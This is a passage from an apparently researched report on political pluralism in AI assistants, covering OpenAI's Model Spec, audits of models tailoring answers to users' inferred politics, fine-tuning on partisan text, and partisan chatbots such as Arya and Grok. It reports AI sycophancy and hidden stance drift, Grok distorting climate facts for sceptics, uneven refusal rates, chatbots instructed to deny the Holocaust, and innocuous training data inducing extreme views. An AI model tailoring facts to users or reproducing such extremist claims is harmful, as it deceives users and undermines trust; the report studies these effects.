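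### One system that adapts to each user

OpenAI proposed the looser version of the shared assistant in a blog post, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), less than three months after releasing ChatGPT. It promised an assistant that each user could customise "up to limits defined by society", and accepted that this would produce answers that other people, including OpenAI itself, strongly disagreed with. It wrote that a monolithic system would be worse, because it would break the company's charter commitment to avoid concentrating power. It also warned that customisation taken to the extreme risked "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". OpenAI wanted the public to help set both the defaults and the limits.

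The *Model Spec* turns this plan into detailed rules, which OpenAI revises every few months. In the October 2025 version, each instruction has a level of authority. Rules that only OpenAI can set come first and mostly forbid seriously harmful behavior, such as helping someone make weapons. Instructions from developers, the customers who build products on OpenAI's models, come next, followed by those from users. Everything else is a default that developers and users can change.

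By default, the model should follow the strongest evidence on factual political questions. On a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should explain the laws, norms and differing views without taking a stance. But if someone asks whether slavery should be legal, it should say plainly that slavery is wrong. When it describes several views, it should present the strongest arguments for each, and give each space in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it.

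Users can ask a model to argue one side, and developers can instruct it to do so in every conversation. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should say no and argue the point, even though the user may not know about the developer's instruction. OpenAI thus explicitly permits one kind of community chatbot, in which a group adds its own system prompt to the model everyone else uses.

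The limits are looser than the phrase "within fixed limits" suggests. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, separates defaults that can shift with context from those that shift only on explicit instruction. Tone is in the first group, so someone who writes casually may get a casual reply. Truthfulness and objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", but an explicit instruction can change them, including the model's "factual stance". OpenAI's absolute rules mostly concern safety, while accuracy is a strong default. Hints about the user's faith therefore shouldn't change the euthanasia figure, but a developer's instruction might, unless the result broke OpenAI's separate policies on deception.

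OpenAI says it will never use system messages in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise objectivity. When it adapts ChatGPT to a particular country, it allows changes to language or tone but not to "the substance or balance of facts". It encourages outside developers to follow the same principles but does not require them to.

Anthropic publishes its rules for Claude as a "constitution", whose current version dates from January 2026. In a November 2025 post on political even-handedness, it scored Claude and competing models on how evenly they treat the two sides and how often they refuse. The political scientist Joan Timoneda points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) that neither that post nor the *Model Spec* states how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. OpenAI's remark about drift comes close to an answer, since a model that follows it would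 not change its stance because of such an inference.

### Three kinds of pluralism

The two versions of the shared assistant correspond to different technical goals. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can serve people who disagree. OpenAI's question about affirmative action shows how the three differ.

Under Overton pluralism, a model should give all the reasonable answers to a question together. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Asked about affirmative action, the model would explain that supporters see it as a way to make up for past injustice, while critics see it as discrimination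 based on group membership.

Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from whichever perspective someone specifies, such as that of a religion or a political philosophy. Asked about affirmative action, a model would answer from an opponent's perspective that a policy cannot end racial discrimination by practising it, and from a supporter's perspective that treating everyone identically now would leave old disadvantages in place.

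Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and the right side is the share of people in group g who give that answer. Suppose that 45 percent of a country support affirmative action, 40 percent oppose it and 15 percent are unsure. If a thousand people asked the model, about 450 would hear a yes, 400 a no and 150 that it was unsure. None of them could tell from a single answer that others had heard something different.

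That makes distributional pluralism a poor goal for an assistant. An assistant designed this way would also repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a population, for instance to try out a survey before paying for real respondents. The stricter version of the shared assistant needs Overton pluralism, and the looser version needs steerability. A community chatbot also needs steerability, but the group fixes the perspective in advance.

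The hard part of Overton pluralism is deciding which views belong in the window. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support, but a poll in Texas and a poll in Sweden would give different windows on gun ownership. A window that is too wide creates false balance, in which a fringe claim appears as one of two equal sides. A model could state how much support each view has, though Sorensen and colleagues noted in 2024 that models struggled to do this.

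A steerable model may change its answer on request and still misrepresent the group it is asked to speak for. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* therefore uses fidelity as the test. A model told to answer as an evangelical might produce an outsider's stereotype of one, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels hide differences among the people they describe. In principle, community chatbots have an advantage because members can read the answers and say whether they recognise themselves.

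A shared system may be able to keep that advantage. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method called Modular Pluralism, in which a general model works with several community-specific models and another model merges their contributions into one reply. Baptists could train the Baptist model, and everyone would still read the same answer. However, whoever runs the merging model decides how much of each contribution to keep. The paper's own method trains one small model to present several perspectives without the other models. This is simpler, but it gives communities no model of their own to control.

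### When adapting becomes flattery

OpenAI's fear that assistants will amplify their users' beliefs has a basis in how companies train them. The people who rate answers in preference training tend to prefer those that agree with them, so models learn to agree with users, a tendency called sycophancy. More information about a user gives a model more views to agree with.

In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tested whether ChatGPT adjusts its answers to a user's politics through memory and custom instructions, which carry information from one conversation to the next. They created one user with views typical of Republicans on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, one with the opposite views, and one who stated none, without ever naming a party. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in fresh conversations. The Republican-sounding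 user's answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, and the Democratic-sounding user's mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. The study is small, covers only GPT-4o, and compares wording more than accuracy, but it suggests that an assistant can adjust its emphasis to politics a user has only implied, on subjects the user has not raised before.

Timoneda's much larger audit, from September 2026, covers 7,500 conversations with six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and xAI's Grok 4.3. The scripted users differed only in the views they revealed. In the abortion conversations, the user revealed a position over seven turns, ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and then asked whether abortion should be legal. The user pressed twice for a direct answer, whatever the model had said. Other conversations dealt with Catalan independence,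 climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless comparison, pineapple on pizza. Timoneda ran each combination of model, topic and user 50 times. The audit let the user's identity emerge in conversation, whereas an earlier experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel had stated it outright.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether each answer took a position and scored those that did from 0 to 10. On abortion, 0 meant illegal in all cases and 10 legal in all cases. An answer that described both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal. Both judges were also among the models tested, but the main results held when Timoneda used either judge alone.

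| Model | Abortion answers refused | Average position, from lowest to highest user group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | moderate overall |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | none |

Grok accommodated only conservatives. With strongly conservative users, it opposed abortion almost every time it took a position, but it gave strongly liberal users answers slightly on the restrictive side of the middle. It was also the only model whose answers about gun control, which the user had not mentioned, followed the user's views on abortion. An earlier release, Grok 3, had accommodated both sides. With refusals counted as neutral, the two releases average 5.10 and 4.72, so a test reporting only the average would have missed most of the change.

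Claude treated users differently mainly in how often it took a position, which it did in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. Some of the positions it gave those conservatives were liberal and some were conservative, so it was not simply agreeing with them. This was still unequal treatment by a company that aims to be even-handed. The pattern did not extend to Catalan independence, on which Claude refused 96 percent of the time regardless of the user's views.

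GPT-5.5's average answer moved more than three points between groups of users, though none of them had asked for a liberal or a conservative reply. This looks like the quiet drift that OpenAI's rules are meant to prevent, although the company says its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. Timoneda accessed GPT-5.5, Claude and Grok through the interfaces that developers use, so people who use the companies' own apps may see somewhat different behaviour.

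Users cannot detect any of this from their own conversations. A liberal whose request Claude refuses cannot know that a conservative got an answer. An openly partisan chatbot is more honest in this respect, because people can see from its name or description which side it is on.

An assistant can adapt to its users without becoming more willing to accept their assumptions. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models invented user profiles, with details such as age, job and personality but not politics. A judge model compared each personalised answer with one written without the profile, so 50 percent would mean no difference. On requests for personal advice, the judge found the personalised answer more emotionally supportive 66 percent of the time, but more accepting of the user's framing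 of the problem only 27 percent of the time.

In debates the effect went the other way. The models took a position, and the user then agreed or disagreed. With a profile, the models were more open to the user's view in 70 percent of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates with one model on both sides. The defender was not significantly more likely to abandon its position just because it had the challenger's profile, but it was when the challenger argued from personal experience. Political questions are probably closer to these debates than to the advice questions, though a test with political profiles might give a different result.

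Supporters of the looser version can reply that a company can keep the facts the same for every user and let other things vary, and the audit partly supports this. On climate change, the average answers of GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral differed by less than 0.2 points between strong sceptics and people who strongly accepted the science. All six models condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it. The same models readily agreed with users about pizza, so their consistency on climate comes from training, not an inability to adapt. Kelley and Riedl likewise found that personal details did not systematically make models more sycophantic on factual questions.

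Grok had no such limit, and it distorted the facts about climate change depending on who was asking. It scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when users had revealed nothing about themselves, but 6.8 with strong sceptics. Roughly a quarter of its answers to sceptics said the warming was mostly natural and the threat exaggerated.

Tone is the easiest thing to leave to users. ForkLog's *OpenAI Introduces Personalization Features for ChatGPT* describes existing settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji. None of these needs to affect what an answer claims. But Kelley and Riedl caution that people may mistake a warm, hedged reply for agreement when a careful reading would show disagreement.

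Emphasis is harder to separate from the facts. If a shopkeeper and a climate campaigner ask about a carbon tax, an assistant could reasonably start with prices for one and emissions for the other. But if it never tells the shopkeeper about emissions, or the campaigner about prices, its answer is slanted even if every sentence is true. A workable rule would let the order and examples vary but require every important fact to appear in both answers. Someone would still have to decide which facts are important, and the shopkeeper and the campaigner might disagree.

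## What a model takes over from a community's writing

A parish that trains a chatbot on its members' forum posts probably wants it to reflect their faith but not their prejudices. The posts contain both, sometimes in the same sentence, and a model trained to predict the next word learns to reproduce all of it. Someone therefore has to separate the two, either in the text before training or in the model afterwards. Most research on whether this can work uses American party politics, because partisans post a great deal and surveys record their views.

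### Partisan tweets

In *COMMUNITYLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) wanted to let Republicans and Democrats explore each other's views by questioning a model of the other side. They tune a language model on a community's writing, turn survey questions into the openings of sentences, have the model complete each opening many times, and average how favourable the completions are.

The researchers gathered about 4.8 million tweets from each side. Users counted as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones, and as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on each side's tweets. They then took 30 people and groups from a national survey of April 2020, including Donald Trump, labour unions and big business. Each model completed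 openings such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a sentiment classifier labelled the results as positive, neutral or negative.

In 97 percent of cases, or about 29 of the 30, the two models correctly predicted which party's supporters rated the person or group more highly, but answering "Democrats" every time would have scored 70 percent. Searching the tweets for each surname and averaging their sentiment scored 93 percent, as did a larger untuned model, GPT-3 Curie, when the prompt began "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican". The test also measures only which party is warmer, not by how much. The models often repeated their training tweets, which already contained about two-thirds of the sentences they produced from the best-performing openings.

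The models picked up each side's vocabulary. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic model's most likely next word was "hero" and the Republican model's was "liar". "Hero" was the Republican model's third most likely word, so that model also reproduced some of the disagreement among Republicans.

A model may copy a community's tone more readily than its positions. In *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies*, He, Guo and colleagues (2023) tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on the same tweets and compared its output with real tweets about five abortion issues. For both parties and all five issues, tuning brought the model's mix of emotions, such as anger, fear and joy, closer to that of real partisans. But in seven of the ten comparisons, it moved the model's mix of stances for and against further away. The emotions had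 started much further off, so there was more room for improvement. Still, a group that trains a model on raw posts should expect it to pick up its members' emotional tone along with their opinions.

### "We are" and "They are"

*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) measures prejudice directly by having models complete sentences that begin with "We are" or "They are". The researchers collected at least 1,000 usable sentences of each type from every model and used a classifier to label their sentiment. A model shows ingroup solidarity if its "We are" sentences are more often positive than its "They are" sentences, and outgroup hostility if its "They are" sentences are more often negative. Because the openings name no group, the test captures a general tendency to speak worse of "them".

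Hu and colleagues tested 77 models and scored sentences that people had written on the web. They also tuned 12 small models, from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families, on the tweets that Jiang and colleagues had collected. Before tuning, GPT-2 continued "They are" with a remark about being able to act as an agent of change. The version tuned on Republican tweets produced "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America", and the version tuned on Democratic tweets produced "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters."

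The results come as odds, which compare the number of negative sentences with the number of all the others. Suppose that 20 percent of a model's "We are" sentences are negative. The odds are then 20 to 80, or 0.25. If the odds for "They are" sentences are k times as high, the negative share of those sentences is

0.25k / (1 + 0.25k)

Before tuning, the odds of being negative were 83 percent higher for an outgroup sentence than for an ingroup sentence (82 percent in the 2023 preprint), so k is 1.83. If 20 percent of ingroup sentences are negative, that means about 31 percent of outgroup sentences are. After tuning, the odds were 550 percent higher, so k is 6.5 and the outgroup share is about 62 percent. The table uses the same 20 percent for the other measurements so that they can be compared.

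| Who or what produced the sentences | Odds of a negative "They are" sentence, compared with "We are" | Negative "They are" sentences if 20% of "We are" sentences are negative |
|---|---|---|
| People writing on the web | 70% higher | 30% |
| 56 models, mostly base models | 115% higher | 35% |
| The 12 small models before tuning | 83% higher | 31% |
| The same models after tuning on partisan tweets | 550% higher | 62% |
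| Chatbots in real conversations | 57% higher | 28% |
| The users in those conversations | 158% higher | 39% |

Models begin with roughly the hostility of ordinary web text, and further training on partisan tweets multiplies it. That training also increased solidarity with the ingroup. The odds of being positive were 86 percent higher for an ingroup sentence than for an outgroup sentence before the training, and 361 percent higher after it.

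The tuned models were small and from an earlier generation. The largest had 3 billion parameters, and most had not been trained as assistants. Elsewhere in the study, models with preference training tended to show less of both biases than their base models, so a group that tunes a modern assistant starts with less of both. Hu and colleagues did not tune such an assistant on tweets. But Llama 2 had already been through preference training when He and colleagues tuned it, and its output still took on partisan emotions.

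### What filtering removes

Hu and colleagues also tried to clean the tweets before training. They picked out sentences containing words such as "we" or "they" and scored their sentiment with VADER, which uses a list of positive and negative words. They then tuned the smallest GPT-2 on seven versions of the data. One version was complete, and the other six left out half or all of the positive ingroup sentences, the negative outgroup sentences, or both.

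Removing half made little difference, and removing all the sentences of one type helped more. When the team removed every sentence of both types, the two biases fell to about the original GPT-2's level or lower, and the tendency to speak better of "us" nearly disappeared. Much of the prejudice therefore came from sentences that software can find, so a community that cares about the problem can reduce it with little effort, though a light clean-up is unlikely to be enough.

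A church would probably prefer to delete only the hostile sentences and keep those expressing its members' affection for one another. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of the same paper, report that doing this left the model's sentences about "them" only slightly more negative. Removing both types also took away the general cheerfulness of the original model's writing.

Hu and colleagues do not report whether the filtered Republican model still expressed Republican views, which is what matters most to a community. The filtering may have reduced the model's hostility while preserving its outlook, or it may have only made the model less Republican, weakening its opinions on taxes and guns as well. Running the survey test from CommunityLM on the filtered models would help show which happened.

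Filtering can also delete true and important statements. "They burned down our church" is a negative sentence about outsiders, but it may accurately record what happened. For a persecuted minority, a filter that drops such sentences reduces hostility toward outsiders but distorts the facts. A filter on positive ingroup sentences could remove "We are forgiven" and "We are proud of our daughters," which a parish would probably want to keep. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a tension between reducing bias and representing a group's views authentically. A human reader could keep the record of the fire and delete an insult that follows it, but people can't review millions of posts this way.

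Automatic classifiers also make mistakes that affect some groups more than others. In *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, Wald and Pfahler (2023) fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on posts from six online communities and scored its replies to questions about different groups. Their toxicity classifier rated the word "gay" as severely toxic, and "poor" counted as negative regardless of the rest of the sentence. Yet an abusive reply about women received a clearly positive sentiment score. A filter built on these tools could delete gay Christians' posts about their own lives while keeping insults.

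Communities also differ in the biases that a filter would need to remove from their text. Before tuning, GPT-Neo's average sentiment, on a scale from -1 to 1, was 0.30 for prompts about Christians and 0.17 for prompts about Muslims. Tuning on a Christian forum widened the gap, to 0.32 and 0.08. Tuning on a Muslim forum almost closed it, at 0.17 and 0.14, mostly because the model became less positive about Christians. Of the 15 groups that Wald and Pfahler asked about, the Muslim forum's model was least positive about homosexual people. A community's text can therefore reduce one bias in the base model and strengthen another, and someone who checks only for hostility between religions would miss the second.

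### Tuning compared with role-play

Most communities are narrower than "left" or "right". In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?* (2025), Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos tried to place models at five points on a scale from progressive left to conservative right. They collected statements by American politicians, placed the politicians on the scale based on the bills they had co-sponsored, and used GPT-4o to turn the statements into first-person answers. They then tuned three models, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, separately for each position.

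Tuning separated distant positions well. On the economic axis of the Political Compass test, which runs from -10 to 10, the progressive-left and centrist models were 2.4 points apart with prompts alone and 7.4 points apart after tuning. Neighbouring positions were harder to tell apart, with about 1 point between the progressive-left and left-wing models and about 1.9 between the two right-wing models. Neither difference was statistically significant. Also naming the position in the tuned models' prompts made little difference.

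A moderate party that tunes a model of this size may therefore get a chatbot that its members cannot tell apart from the hard-liners' chatbot. A larger model might draw finer distinctions, but Paschalides and colleagues did not test one. They also did not measure hostility, so their results do not show whether politicians' policy statements are safer training material than tweets.

*A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models* (Korver, Mostagir and Reda, April 2026), which shares two authors with PoliTune, returns to the side effects of tuning. It compares Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both tuned on PoliTune's data, with seven models that had only a system prompt telling them to act as a left-wing or right-wing person. Those seven include the original versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and the much larger GPT-4.1.

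Each model completed sentences about invented Americans, such as Marisol, a 26-year-old marketing associate in Miami who lives with her grandmother. The models described her once as a liberal and once as a conservative, with everything else unchanged. Korver and colleagues then compared how positive the two sets of descriptions were. A gap of 1 point means the balance of positive over negative descriptions differed by ten percentage points. The researchers also gave the tuned models multiple-choice questions on formal logic and logical fallacies.

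| Model and its assigned politics | Points in favour of its own side, tuned | Points in favour of its own side, role-playing | Logic questions right, before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, left | 0.50 | 1.62 | 61%, then 51% |
| Llama 3 8B, right | 1.00 | 1.50 | 61%, then 61% |
| Mistral 7B, left | 1.25 | 3.25 | 51%, then 45% |
| Mistral 7B, right | 0.50 | 2.50 | 51%, then 27% |

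In all four pairs, the tuned model treated the other side more fairly than the role-playing one, although tuning generally shifted the models' stated politics more than role-playing did. With only 40 profiles, half a point amounts to about two sentences, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The larger models were generally less fair when role-playing, and GPT-4.1 favoured its own side by more than 3 points in both directions. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) similarly reports that larger models with political personas protected their own side and played down attacks on opponents when judging hate speech.

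The tuned models produced some hostile text. The left-tuned Llama was more toxic about conservative politicians than about liberal ones, by 2.4 points out of 10. The gap was larger for the role-playing version, at 4.0 points.

The most likely reason the tuned models were more civil is that PoliTune trained them on social media posts rewritten by a large model, and rewriting can remove anger while leaving the opinion in place. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) similarly found that ChatGPT brought replies closer to the politics of the posts they answered but reduced hostility and toxicity. A role-playing model, by contrast, relies only on what it has already learned about how a right-wing person sounds, and much of that probably comes from people arguing online. Korver and colleagues did not tune a model on the raw posts,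 so they could not confirm that the rewriting made the difference.

The loss in reasoning is harder to explain. The right-tuned Mistral scored little better than guessing on MMLU, a test with four answer choices per question. Korver and colleagues blame the quality of the data, but the right-tuned Llama learned from the same data and lost almost nothing, so the loss must depend on how the data combined with the model and training settings. The tuned models, especially the right-leaning ones, also tended to lose more accuracy than the models prompted to role-play on questions that invite common misconceptions. A group might therefore get a politer but less reliable chatbot by tuning than by prompting.

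Both tuned models date from 2024 and are small by present standards, and tuning may harm newer ones less. The comparison between the two Llamas and the two Mistrals suggests that a group cannot know in advance how tuning will affect its own model, so it would have to test the model with the same questions before and after tuning.

### When the text contains no hostility

Filtering and rewriting both rely on the prejudice being in the community's text. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested what happens when it is not. They tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 answers to economics questions, written in dry academic prose and favouring free markets and limited government. Another company's model, Claude Opus 4, wrote the answers under instructions not to mention parties or politicians. The researchers checked the answers by hand, and the answers also passed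 OpenAI's screening. A second set contained left-leaning answers to the same questions.

Training on either the right-leaning or the left-leaning economics set changed the model's answers on subjects absent from the training data, including criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. The researchers wrote 85 prompts to test for hard-right views and 85 for hard-left ones, and a judge model scored how extreme the answers were, from 0 to 1. The right-leaning set raised the score on the hard-right prompts from 0.09 to 0.28, and the left-leaning set raised the score on the hard-left prompts from 0.11 to 0.37. Training on 100 answers expressing a taste for country music raised the hard-right score to 0.65.

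When asked leading questions, one of the models tuned on right-leaning economics attributed most of the gap in IQ scores between Black and white people to genes. The left-leaning model argued for political violence, though the prompt had asked for the best case for a violent revolution. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test changed by at most one percentage point, so a maker who checked only general ability would not have noticed the bias. Mixing in neutral training data did not remove the effect.

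The explanation suggested earlier for Cosmarch's doubts about vaccines would also fit here, since some people who argue for free markets online also hold ugly views. If it is right, the prejudice in a community's chatbot need not come from the community. A parish of kind and tolerant people could end up with a chatbot that has the prejudices of other people online who write like them, and removing prejudiced text from the parish's own archive would not prevent it.

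Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples into a prompt, without tuning the model. The answers shifted in the same direction as with tuning, but less far. Korver and colleagues had found more bias from prompting than from tuning. The two results are compatible because the prompts differed. Korver and colleagues told the model to act as a right-wing person, which calls for the whole stereotype, whereas the five answers about economics that Graham and colleagues used only hint at a stereotype.

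Style alone can be enough to shift a model's political answers. In an informal experiment, a researcher had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 848 passages of an essay on evolution by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-4o-mini then rated almost all the rewritten passages as politically neutral. After tuning on them, GPT-4.1 gave markedly more authoritarian answers on the Political Compass questionnaire. Tuning on an equal mix of rewritten and original passages produced a smaller shift in the same direction. Trump's style is unusually easy to recognise, and a questionnaire doesn't show how the model would behave in ordinary use. GPT-4o-mini also judged the neutrality of its own rewrites, so it may have missed political content it had added.

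Graham and colleagues found something similar with a less famous style. They rewrote accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine, keeping the content. A model tuned on the rewritten answers pushed back less against users with dangerous delusions, scoring 0.58 compared with 0.74 for the original model. A community that wants its chatbot to sound like its members may therefore also change how the chatbot behaves.

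GPT-4.1 is much closer than GPT-2 to the assistants people use today, though it is older than the GPT-5.5 that Timoneda audited. The effect also appeared in Gemma 3, the kind of open model a small group might download. But the most extreme answers came from prompts written to provoke them, and the study does not show how often an ordinary user would get one.

A model's label does not reliably predict the direction of its bias, either. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, compared Gemma 3 with three versions that other developers had tuned for Ukrainian or Russian speakers. They asked each model in Ukrainian, Russian and English about ten disputed claims from the war, such as whether Ukrainians and Russians are "one people". A Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when the questions were in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most firmly.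 The researchers attribute this to the content and languages of the training text and the wording of the prompts. The developers had tuned these versions for a language and culture, not a political line, so the result does not contradict the partisan experiments. But a Ukrainian school that chose a chatbot for its national origin and tested it only in Ukrainian could have missed the weakness.

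## How partisan chatbots on the market behave

The tuned models described so far were research projects, but Arya, Truth Search and Grok have real users. Their owners consider the default assistants too liberal and offer these chatbots as alternatives. Arya belongs to Gab, a far-right social network, and Truth Search to Truth Social, Donald Trump's network. Grok comes from Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, and replies to users on his network X. Gab gave its chatbot partisan instructions, Truth Social limited the sources its chatbot uses, and xAI has repeatedly adjusted its own large model.

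### Arya

Gab's founder, Andrew Torba, a self-described Christian nationalist, launched the company's AI service in early 2024. Users could talk to more than 100 simulated characters, including Adolf Hitler, according to *Gab AI*, a report by FCAS, a group that campaigns against antisemitism. Tech Against Terrorism's *News Mention* reproduces a WIRED headline from that year reporting that Gab had instructed its chatbots to deny the Holocaust. Gab therefore introduced this factual distortion and outgroup hostility deliberately, whereas the models tuned on partisan tweets picked up hostility by accident.

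Gab's critics often say that the company trained its chatbots to deny the Holocaust, not just instructed them to. The World Jewish Congress made that claim in a report that Torba called "bogus", according to the Daily Dot, and Combat Antisemitism Movement's *MechaHitler and the new age of digital antisemitism* repeats it. The distinction matters because an instruction is far easier to remove than something learned in training. Only the instructions are well documented. FCAS writes that Gab trained its model on posts from its own network, but also that there is no public information about how Gab trained it.

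In July 2025 Gab began letting people on X tag its chatbot in a post to get a reply. Within a few weeks, users had tagged it in more than 92,000 posts, and it had answered about 62 percent of them. FCAS collected replies that disputed the Holocaust's death toll, called the massacre of 7 October 2023 a false-flag operation and claimed that Jews control the media and finance. About a quarter of the chatbot's replies touched on antisemitism, Jewish culture or Israel, though that share partly reflects what users chose to ask. FCAS does not count how many of those replies were hostile, so its examples show that the chatbot made such claims in public, but not how often.

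A few months later, Myers and Thompson (2025) described more ordinary slanted answers in the New York Times article *Right-Wing Chatbots Turbocharge America's Political and Cultural Wars*. Arya and another right-wing chatbot, Enoch, promoted Christian nationalism, called protests political violence and played down violence by right-wing groups.

Gab now describes Arya as "built with Christian values and conservative principles". Torba uses similarly mild language on his *Parallel Polis Podcast*, where he invites listeners to imagine AI that reflects their Christian values. But in July 2025, after Grok had briefly praised Hitler, he boasted in an email to Gab's users that the same lack of censorship was "a foundational feature" of Arya. A customer cannot learn from any of these descriptions whether Gab has removed the instructions that WIRED found.

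### Truth Search

Truth Social did much less to its chatbot, Truth Search, which runs on Perplexity, a general "answer engine" that searches the web and writes a reply from what it finds. Brookings tested Truth Search and found little sign that anyone had fine-tuned it to be conservative. It cited the same handful of mostly conservative outlets whatever the question, so Truth Social seems to have changed only the sources.

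Those outlets often had no relevant articles. When the researchers asked whether public money should support independent broadcasters, only one of the articles Truth Search cited was about public broadcasting. The others covered subjects such as education, Trump at the United Nations and the Chinese Communist Party. When this happens, the underlying model answers much as it would without the library, but the reader sees the names of familiar conservative outlets under an opinion that did not come from them.

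A narrow set of sources probably matters more for news. The model finished training before yesterday's events, so when someone asks what Congress did yesterday, the answer is based entirely on the outlets Truth Search consults. If those outlets left out a damaging detail, the answer would leave it out too. Brookings asked for opinions, not news, so it could not measure this effect.

### Grok

The best-known changes to Grok were to its system prompt. In February 2025, users found an instruction in the prompt, which xAI left open to inspection, to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI for making the change without asking anyone. xAI withdrew the instruction.

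On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated topics. Someone who asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary got a discussion of violence against white farmers and an anti-apartheid song. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation to tell Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", but it did not name the person. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the company promised to publish the prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and hire a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

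Grok also questioned the Holocaust's death toll that month. Futurism quotes Grok as attributing this to a rogue employee, but that is weak evidence because a chatbot has no reliable access to the reasons its answers changed.

In July Musk intervened openly after a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". He apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". A change this fast seems more likely to have come from a new system prompt than from fine-tuning, which Brookings considers the most likely source of Grok's changes. Platformer reports that two computer scientists had pointed to the prompt to explain the sudden change in May. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that by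 8 July the published prompt included an instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased.

PolitiFact reported that Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks that week, and that xAI took it offline for a time. Grok also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update to code outside the language model. The company said outdated instructions had led Grok, for about 16 hours, to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Torba, the owner of Arya, instead praised Grok's statements as "glorious" and "true".

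Later versions of Grok have been calmer, though they still differ from their competitors. In May 2026 Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, published a study of how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok answered more than 3,100 questions about the news. Biased answers from the first three leaned left, while Grok's leaned mostly right, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Nearly 52 percent of Grok's answers about elections contained a factual error, compared with nearly 36 percent for all four chatbots together. If each answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 31 percent. Political tailoring could explain Grok's extra errors, but so could weak sources, and Forum AI found fault with the sources of all four chatbots.

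### The Brookings quizzes

Brookings gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots, apparently in the autumn of 2025. It classed five of them, including Grok, as mainstream, and the other two were Arya and Truth Search. It did not test a chatbot made for the left. The Political Compass has 62 statements to agree or disagree with and places people on an economic and a social scale. The Political Typology Quiz from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has 16 questions and sorts people into types that run from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

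The researchers opened a new chat for every question, asked the chatbot for its preference and told it to choose one of the listed answers. If it declined, they repeated the demand up to five times. They collected three responses to each question and entered the most common one into the quiz, or the middle one if all three differed.

Arya scored as a "faith and flag conservative" on Pew's quiz and as the most conservative of the seven chatbots on both scales of the Political Compass. When rating the two American parties from 0 to 100 for Pew's quiz, Arya gave the Democrats 20 and the Republicans 70. Nearly every other chatbot gave both parties 50 or did not answer.

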